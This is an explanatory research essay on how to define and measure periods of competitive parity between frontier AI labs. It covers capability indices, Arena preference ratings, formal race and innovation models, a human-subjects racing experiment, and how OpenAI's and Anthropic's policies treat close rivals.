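# Defining and Measuring Periods of Competitive Parity among Frontier AI Labs

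## What a parity period is

A parity period is a stretch of time, of at least a stated length, during which the capability gap between rival AI developers' best models stays within a stated threshold. The dates of such periods depend heavily on the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes a capability score for most major language models. On its figures from mid-2026, the two highest-scoring companies were within one point of each other on 28 of the 306 days from 7 August 2025 to 8 June 2026, and within five points on all 306.

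The dates matter because of a common argument in AI governance, also found in formal models of technology races, that close rivalry makes developers less careful. A company that fears losing first place next month has a reason to cut its testing short this month. To test the argument, researchers have to compare what companies did when they were nearly level with what they did when one was well ahead. Suppose a company gave outside testers thirty days with one model and ten days with its successor. The drop supports the argument only if the company's rivals were closer at the later release. Moving the threshold from five points to one can put that release outside the parity period, so that the same drop counts against the argument.

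### Labs, models and scores

A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples, and xAI and Meta have also come close to the top. Each lab sells a family of models under one name, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and brings out new versions every few weeks or months. A lab releases a version by making it available to people outside the company, for instance in an app or through a paid interface for programmers.

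A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix. The leading models eventually get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, and it then no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

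A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. On Arena, the best-known leaderboard, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to rate each model on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses Arena. Arena also sells evaluations.

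Sources also differ on what counts as one model. Many model versions have settings that control how much computation the model uses before it answers. Arena rates some of these settings separately. It listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 on its high setting and at 1,496 in a separate entry without that setting (Arena, 2026). Epoch AI's table gives all the settings of that model a single score.

### Gap and lag in an invented example

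Take two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, and an index on which they make four releases between them. The record ends on 30 September.

| Date | Release | Score | Gap from that date | Lab ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder 1 | 100 | none yet | Alder |
| 1 March | Birch 1 | 96 | 4 points | Alder |
| 1 May | Alder 2 | 106 | 10 points | Alder |
| 1 July | Birch 2 | 108 | 2 points | Birch |

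The gap is the difference between the two labs' best models, in the units of the measure. A lab's position is whether it is ahead or behind. From 1 July, Birch leads Alder by two points. The gap is the same for both labs, but they may well behave differently because one is ahead and the other is behind.

The lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. When Birch reaches 96 points on 1 March, Alder has been above that score for 59 days. Neither lab releases anything more until May, so the gap stays at four points while the lag grows to 119 days by 30 April. The same thing happens from July, when Birch passes Alder's score of 106. Alder's lag starts at zero and grows to 91 days by the end of September, while the gap stays at two points. On a chart of each lab's best score over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the two lines and the lag is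 the horizontal distance. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the lag between freely downloadable and closed models, and between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Measuring a lag also requires a rule for matching models, because two models rarely get exactly the same score. For example, no Alder model scored 96. As scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can match the follower's model to the leader's next-higher-scoring model, to its next-lower-scoring model, or to a smooth trend fitted through all the leader's models, and each choice gives a different lag in months.

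The amount of time a score gap represents also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. The rate for older kinds of models was 6 points a year. A seven-point gap therefore represents six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. But dividing a gap by an average rate is an unreliable way to estimate a lag. According to Epoch AI, in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by 8 points and by four months on average. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year would have given a lag of nearly seven months.

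Neither number measures how long a follower would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats this catch-up time as a separate quantity, defined as how long a leader could halt and still be ahead. Gan's model covers two countries and uses illustrative inputs. The follower starts six months behind, within the four-to-eight-month range that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates for the leading country's lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also reports that estimate. The follower needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because it makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances and has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap.

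The same scores give the invented labs different parity periods depending on the threshold and minimum duration chosen. With a threshold of five points and a minimum duration of thirty days, the labs have two parity periods, from 1 March to 30 April and from 1 July to 30 September, which together cover 153 of the 214 days on which both labs had a model. Lowering the threshold to three points leaves only the second period, and raising it to ten puts the labs at parity throughout. Keeping the threshold at five points but raising the minimum duration to ninety days removes the first period.

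### Turnover, crowding and market competition

A lead spell is the time that one model, or one lab, stays in first place. In the example, Alder 1 leads for 120 days and Alder 2 for 61, but Alder as a lab leads for 181. The difference matters for a finding in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, took this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer and wrote that the lead had changed hands 17 times.

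Many of those changes were between models from the same company. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed one another in first place from 10 June to 17 November 2025. That counts as three lead spells for models, but OpenAI led for all 161 days, and from August onwards its nearest rival was about three points behind. A lab could also stay first for a year with a rival half a point behind it throughout. Lead spells measure only how often the leader changes, so identifying a parity period requires measuring the gap between labs.

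A closely scored top ten can mislead in the same way. On 22 November 2026, only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on Arena's text leaderboard. Six of the ten were Anthropic's, three were Google's and one was Meta's, while OpenAI had none in the top fifteen. The leader was 7 points ahead of second place, but both models were Google's, and the best model from another lab was 15 points behind the leader. In mid-July, the leader was one point ahead of second place. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Anthropic models in the first five places and Meta's model in sixth, again 15 points below the leader.

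To get round this, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, counted developers as well as models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model on Arena shrank by 53 percent, and the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. The growth in developers is evidence that more companies have come near the front. But 100 points is a wide band compared with the 15 that separated the top two labs in November, and more developers can enter that band while the leader is still clearly ahead.

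A market can be competitive without parity, because buyers weigh price and habit as well as capability. In November, Arena listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro 46 points below the leader and described it as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. Raman and colleagues measured usage separately, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The effective number of developers there grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is one divided by the sum of squared market shares, so it equals the number of developers when all have equal shares. Parity can also exist without much competition, since two equally capable labs could divide a market between them and compete little.

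### The choices behind a set of dates

Dating a parity period requires choosing which labs to compare, what quantity to compare them on, what threshold and minimum duration to apply, and which dates and version of the data to use.

The count given at the start depends on which labs are compared. It uses the top two labs on each day, which in August 2025 were OpenAI and xAI, 2.9 points apart. OpenAI and Anthropic were 5.7 points apart at the time, so that pair was not at parity on all 306 days. Comparing a fixed pair suits a study of one rivalry, while comparing each day's top two suits a study of how secure the leader is. Requiring three or four labs to be level at once will produce fewer and shorter periods than either method.

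The quantity may be an Arena rating, a combined benchmark score, a lag in months, a market share or the number of days between rival releases. These measures can produce different rankings as well as different gaps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still first on Epoch AI's table in June 2026, 0.3 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI had no model in Arena's top six a month later. An overall score also hides differences between tasks. Raman and colleagues found that some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses in every quarter they studied, so labs that are level overall may be far apart in coding or mathematics.

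Epoch AI used no threshold when it measured lead spells, so any higher score counted as a change at the top. When it compared American and Chinese models, it treated scores within one point as equal. Another option is to call two labs level whenever their margins of error overlap, but a noisier measure would then find more parity. For example, the interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 runs from 158.4 to 170.3, and with intervals that wide most of the leading models overlap. A threshold in points or months, based on how large a lead would plausibly matter to the labs, avoids this problem, but whoever sets it has to justify the number.

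A parity period needs a minimum duration to be more than a snapshot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI as within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026. By late November, neither xAI nor OpenAI had a model in the top fifteen. The March figures cannot show whether the four had been that close for a week or for half a year. A very short minimum will count the few days between one lab's release and a rival's response, while a long one will exclude shorter periods that the labs themselves may have experienced as intense competition.

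The timing of a parity period depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024, but the version it scored as released on 16 April 2025. An analyst who uses the first date places OpenAI's advance almost four months earlier. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far academic papers trail the best models, counts only models that were publicly or commercially available on a given day. Leaderboards add their own delays. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists one setting of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as joining the web-development board on 1 October and the text board on 2 October.

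The scores also change, because Epoch AI fits them all jointly and new results can shift the score of a model whose own results are unchanged. In a table whose newest models date from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the mid-2026 table, GPT-5.2 is ahead, at 153.8 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4, and the gap has narrowed from two points to less than half a point. The version of a data series as of a given date is called a data vintage. The later vintage is probably the better estimate of the two models' capabilities, since it draws on more evidence. But the labs didn't have it when they made their release decisions in 2025, so a study of how those decisions responded to rivals may need the scores available at the time.

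## What race models and company policies mean by "close"

The right way to define and measure "close" depends on the claim a study is testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, economists' models of innovation, and the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic all refer to how close a rival is, but they use different quantities for closeness. They also differ on whether a close rival makes a developer more or less careful.

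### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Precautions slow a team down, and going from full precautions to none raises its score by one point. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

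A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, the teams' capabilities typically differ by much more than the one point a team can gain by dropping precautions, so dropping them is less likely to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

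The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose they all know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team's payoff is almost s − Δ if it overtakes and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These are equal at s = Δ/e, so overtaking is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is higher than that. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken, and can take full precautions once the margin reaches e.

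If each team knows only its own capability, it cannot respond to the margin. With n teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Weak teams take the most risks because they will probably lose anyway and a lower safety level does them little harm.

If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The lower safety also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to this expected loss gives the formula. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

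For a numerical case, take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and give the leader a capability of 1.2.

| What the teams know | Leader's safety if the rival is at 1.0 (gap 0.2) | Leader's safety if the rival is at 0.6 (gap 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Every team's capability | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nobody's | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With public capabilities, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 percent to 40 percent. In the other two rows, the leader behaves the same however close its rival is. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 25 percent when neither team knows either capability, 50 percent when each team knows only its own, and 52 percent when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance is always the safest case. Public knowledge can still be safer than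 private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low.

So the gap matters in this model only if the teams can see it. Frontier labs fall between the public and private cases, since they can test each other's released models but not those still in development. A gap in published scores is a reasonable measure of closeness to the extent that labs judge their rivals by released models.

The model also implies a threshold for closeness. A leader begins to give up precautions when the gap falls below e, which at maximum enmity equals the entire speed advantage of taking no precautions. For example, if skipping all safety work would bring a release forward by two months, two labs at maximum enmity are close when less than two months separates them. A lab with a one-month lead would take half of the full precautions. To set a threshold this way, an analyst needs an estimate of how much time precautions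 add, which no leaderboard provides. Below the threshold, safety falls in proportion to the gap, so in the example the leader's safety is nine times higher at a gap of 0.9 than at 0.1. A study that records only whether the labs were at parity would miss this difference.

Once the leader knows the gap to second place, rivals further back have no effect on its behavior. More teams still make the race more dangerous on average, because the top two of five random draws tend to be closer together than two draws alone. Going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 52 to 75 percent in the public case. When nobody knows anything, no gap is visible, so the number of teams affects safety directly, and the same increase in teams raises the average chance of disaster from 25 to 70 percent. The gap between the top two would therefore be a sensible measure for labs that know a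 lot about one another, and a count of developers near the front would be sensible for labs that know little.

### Innovation and response time

Economists have mostly studied close rivalry to explain how fast firms innovate. In step-by-step models, which Philippe Aghion and co-authors developed, a firm advances one step at a time and must draw level with a leader before it can pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two level firms earn 2 each, a firm one step ahead earns 10, and a firm one step behind earns nothing. The next innovation is then worth 8 to a level firm and 2 to a follower. If competition gets fiercer and level firms earn only 1 each, the innovation is worth 9 to a level firm and 1 to a follower. Level firms innovate to escape each other, while a firm several steps behind may give up. The combined effect can be an inverted U, in which more competition raises innovation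 up to a point and lowers it after that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) traces this pattern to a 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues.

In step-by-step models, closeness is the number of rungs between two firms, and it affects how much effort they make. These models predict safety only if one assumes that faster work means less testing. With that assumption, they lead to the same conclusion as Armstrong and colleagues, that level labs are the ones to worry about. They also imply that a lab far behind is less of a worry, because it slows down. An analyst who wants to test this has to decide what counts as a rung, such as a model generation or a certain number of index points.

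In preemption models, a firm would prefer to wait but fears that its rival will move first. A lab with a finished model might want two more months of testing. If it expects its rival to launch in six weeks, it will want to launch in five, and the rival, expecting that, will want to launch in four. How early they launch depends on how quickly a rival can respond. Going first earns little if the rival can match a launch within a week, so both labs can wait, but it is worth a great deal if a response takes half a year. So two pairs of labs with the same gap in scores may face very different pressure to launch early.

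In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI safety. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety level, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at its own slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. More capability raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's.

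Fudenberg and Koh compare two equilibria. If the risk is low, the only one of the two that exists is a race at full speed. If the risk is high, the firms "pace" instead. A firm that is behind always races. The leader goes no more than a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting is not worthwhile. Firms that are level with each other pause together, as long as they are not too far past the safety level. Level firms can therefore be the careful ones in this equilibrium, which is the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues predict.

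At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the same gap can go with either. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20 and the follower 0.10. If the follower will keep racing whatever happens, the leader races too, because it earns 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down until the follower catches up. If both firms will slow down once they are level, the leader prefers to wait. A test that relies on gaps alone can't distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do.

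In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing also depends on how quickly each firm can detect that the other has sped up. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the other notices. Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing holds. The following figures use the profit and discount rates from one of their examples, with safety advancing at half the maximum development speed, and assume for simplicity that disaster risk is constant beyond the safety level. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. At a risk of 0.75 per unit of time, the longest lag is 0.27 units. At 0.9 it is 0.61 units, and at 1 or above the firms can sustain pacing at any lag. The firms start exactly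 level in every case, so a score gap would not distinguish a pair that can sustain pacing from a pair that can't.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han puts people into a race like these. Its rules come from the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), where players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe players move faster but may lose everything they have earned. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, unsafe play spreads unless the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, even though everyone would be better off playing safe once the risk is above 33 percent. In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, safe strategies usually do better. Closeness matters in this model as distance to the finish line, which a comparison between two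 labs' scores doesn't measure.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. This risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

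The predictions the two researchers registered in advance failed. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the two groups made unsafe moves equally often (t = −0.01, p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. They added the 10 percent group after the first results departed from their model. That group differed from the other two (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016), but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression coefficients and the discussion indicate less.

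The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The table gives logistic regression coefficients, where a positive number means an unsafe move was more likely. The last column comes from the type of model the researchers preregistered.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Main model | Main model, adding the player's first move | Preregistered type of model |
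|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Lead over the opponent, per step | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Extra effect of a lead if the player's own last move was unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |

The opponent's last move is a better-supported predictor of unsafe play than the player's position. In the middle column, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent's last move was unsafe. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but whether this result is significant at the usual 5 percent level depends on the statistical model.

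The third row further complicates the paper's title. For a player whose last move was unsafe and whose opponent's was safe, the effect of a lead is −0.296 + 0.466, or about +0.17, so being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression without these combined effects also gives a small positive coefficient for a lead (0.106, p < 0.1). The likely reason is that players get ahead by making unsafe moves, and winners made more of them than losers. The same problem would affect a study of real labs, since a lab may be ahead because it has been spending less time on safety.

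Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients are associations, because each move depends on everything both players have done before. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much unsafe play competition itself caused. The regressions count a player's lead as positive when ahead and negative when behind, so they test whether unsafe play varied with being ahead or behind. Testing whether nearly level pairs played less safely than pairs who were far apart would require the size of the gap, regardless of who was in front. Players also had no way to drop out, and unsafe moves paid more every round, so the experiment provides little evidence about the discouraged laggards of the step-by-step models.

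### Rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Companies have written conditions about their rivals into their policies. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project if it "comes close to building AGI before we do". The Charter defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

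The promise's status is less certain than that wording suggests. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. However, the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists the promise as having survived the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter.

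In the Charter, "close" means close to building AGI. A rival could be well ahead of OpenAI on every leaderboard without triggering the promise if AGI were ten years away. The Charter's example condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, can be read in two ways. If "success" means building AGI at all, two evenly matched labs could each have a 70 percent chance, and each would meet the condition from the other's point of view. If it means building AGI first, they can't both have a better-than-even chance, so a rival would have to be ahead to meet the condition. Either reading requires a judgement about a particular company's values and a forecast of its chance of success, which past scores could inform but not replace.

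OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, has a different condition. Version 2 (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach. As summarised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

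As summarized, the condition doesn't require the rival to be level with OpenAI. A lab a year behind could meet it if its system was dangerous enough and its safeguards were weaker. To check whether the condition held on a given date, an analyst would need the rival's release date, an assessment of its model against OpenAI's definition of high risk, and a comparison of the two companies' safeguards. The clause resembles the experiment's best-supported result, in that a rival's last move changes what a company may do next. But unlike the players in the experiment, OpenAI has limited how far it may go in response.

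Anthropic's conditions are more elaborate. An appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do depending on its competitors. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December. The company introduced this approach in February 2026 because it saw a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead.

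The strictest commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy does not quantify "soon" or "significant".

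If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can show that its own risks are contained, Anthropic separately commits to matching or exceeding their precautions, and to delaying until it can. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

A model is highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says that it has met this threshold,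 based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says that this model has probably not met it. The filing doesn't establish that a highly capable model already exists, but a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" is enough for the first half of the test, so the filing makes the condition about competitors more pressing.

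That condition concerns how long competitors will take to reach a fixed capability. A lag on a chart is a poor substitute, because a company deciding how long it can delay needs to know the catch-up time, which Gan treats as a separate quantity. The evidence would also have to cover competitors' unreleased models.

Anthropic also asks for clear evidence that it is ahead, so when it is uncertain about its rivals, it treats them as close. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. An analyst who applied the same rule to published scores would call labs level whenever their margins of error overlapped, which would include most of the leading labs on Epoch AI's index.

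A delay by Anthropic isn't proof that it believes it has a significant lead, because the policy also allows it to delay in other circumstances. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's published risk reports are a better source for determining when it believed it had a lead. If Anthropic relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead in a high-risk situation, the policy requires the report to compare its current and future models and safeguards with those of competitors. Such comparisons would record what the company believed at the time, which can't be recovered from a later estimate of the true gap.

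The three policies also imply opposite behaviour. OpenAI is supposed to stop competing if a rival comes close to AGI, but it may lower its requirements, within limits, if a rival is careless. Anthropic's strictest commitment no longer applies if it loses a clear lead, although another would apply if its rivals were careful. So even if every company kept its word, a study that pooled the companies might find no overall relation between closeness and caution.

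### Four quantities to measure

These uses of "close" come down to four quantities, each with its own public data and its own blind spots.

| Quantity | Where it matters | Nearest public data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Armstrong and colleagues; step-by-step models | Difference in rating or index points between the top two labs, or the lag in months | What precautions cost in the same units, and the strength of unreleased models |
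| Position | Fernández Domingos and Han | Which lab has the higher score on each day | Whether the leader got ahead by taking less care |
| Response time | Fudenberg and Koh; Anthropic's clause on having a lead | Days from one lab's release to a rival's first model at least as good | How long the rival had known of the advance, and how long it held back a finished model |
| Chance of winning | OpenAI's Charter | Forecasts for each company, or how often labs with a given deficit have later taken the lead | An agreed finish line |

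Applying OpenAI's clause on careless rivals requires a record of the safeguards each rival used at its last release, as does looking for the experiment's best-supported result among real labs.

A team's chance of winning may not depend on the size of the gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the leader always wins, however small its margin, and the margin affects only how much safety the leader gives up to stay in front. When no team knows any capabilities, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, even if their actual capabilities are far apart. An estimate based on how often trailing labs have taken the lead would fall between these extremes. It would also depend on the period chosen, since a lab's chance of being first a month from now differs from its chance of being first in two years.

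The invented labs Alder and Birch show how position and response time can lead to different explanations of a single release. Birch trailed by ten points until 1 July, when it released Birch 2 and went two points ahead. Suppose Birch had tested that model for only ten days, much less than its previous one. Birch was behind while it was deciding how long to test, so its position fits the idea that labs cut corners when they are behind. Its response time to Alder 2 was 61 days, while Alder had still not answered Birch 2 after 91 days. If Birch had expected such a slow response, it had more to gain from going first.

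If closeness is measured by the size of the gap, whether Birch was close depends on the day. Armstrong and colleagues' model would use the two-point gap on 1 July, because it counts the system a team is about to finish as part of that team's capability. If Birch judged the race by public scores, it was reacting to the ten-point gap of the day before, and its short test would count as carelessness by a lab that was not close. A researcher can test either interpretation if the dataset records the gap on both days, with a sign to show which lab was ahead.

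## Closeness in human preference ratings

Arena's ratings are the obvious place to start measuring the gap between two labs. Arena gives each model a single rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often users would prefer one model's answers to the other's.

### From votes to ratings

A simple leaderboard could rank models by the share of votes they win, but that would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method that turns the results of paired contests into one strength for each competitor. On Arena's scale, the expected win rate of one model against another is:

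1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the first model's rating minus the second's. A gap of zero gives the first model a 50 percent chance of winning, 100 points gives 64 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. The 10 and 400 in the formula are conventions from chess. *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind all the leaderboards at Arena (formerly LMArena), fits the Bradley-Terry model by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

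Suppose model A wins 55 percent of its votes against B, and B wins 55 percent against C, but nobody has compared A with C. The fitted ratings put A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. A is therefore 70 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 60 percent of votes against C.

The accuracy of that prediction depends on the rating model's assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three: the contests are an unbiased sample, strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and a chain of contests links every AI model to every other.

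### The March 2026 ratings as win rates

The table converts Stanford HAI's March 2026 ratings into win rates for Anthropic, which was then in first place.

| Lab | Best rating | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51.2% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51.3% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53.2% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 57.7% |
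| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61.2% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 72.5% |

When two models have nearly equal ratings, a seven-point gap changes the expected share of votes by about one percentage point. OpenAI, the lowest of the top four, would have won about 47 of every 100 votes against Anthropic. Someone who compared the two a few times could not have told which had the higher rating.

Close preference ratings mean that users like two models about equally, mostly in everyday chat. The models can answer routine questions equally well and still differ greatly on hard ones. Combined benchmark scores are a better guide to such differences.

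Stanford HAI also compares countries. In March 2026 the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which gives the American model an expected win rate of 56 percent. Stanford HAI describes this as a 2.7 percent lead and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed".

The 2.7 percent figure has no meaning, because the scale has no true zero. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so shifting every rating by the same amount does not change any prediction, and the expected win rate here stays at 56 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would give the two models scores of 2,503 and 2,464, a lead of 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make the lead 8.4 percent.

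Percentages can also obscure a change in the gap. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the best American model, which Stanford HAI gives as 0.4 percent. By March 2026 the gap between the countries was 2.7 percent, wider than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI. The best American model's expected win rate rose from 51 to 56 percent between the two dates, although both gaps look negligible as percentages. A threshold set as a percentage would also loosen as ratings rose, since one percent is 11 points for a follower rated 1,100 and 15 points for one rated 1,500.

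### Three ways to set a threshold

An analyst could consider two labs at parity when the confidence intervals around their ratings overlap, when the leader's expected win rate is below a fixed figure, or when the gap between their ratings is below a fixed number of points.

Overlapping intervals are a flawed measure of parity because they depend on how many people have voted. An undated Arena list that leaves out tied votes gives Google's best model a rating of 1,550 ± 13, from 3,309 votes, and Meta's best model 1,533 ± 8, from 9,426 votes. The intervals run from 1,537 to 1,563 and from 1,525 to 1,541, so they overlap by four points. Another Google model on the list has 15,792 votes and a margin of ± 7. If more votes reduced the top model's margin to ± 7 and its rating stayed the same, its interval would start at 1,543, and the statistical tie would end without either model having changed.

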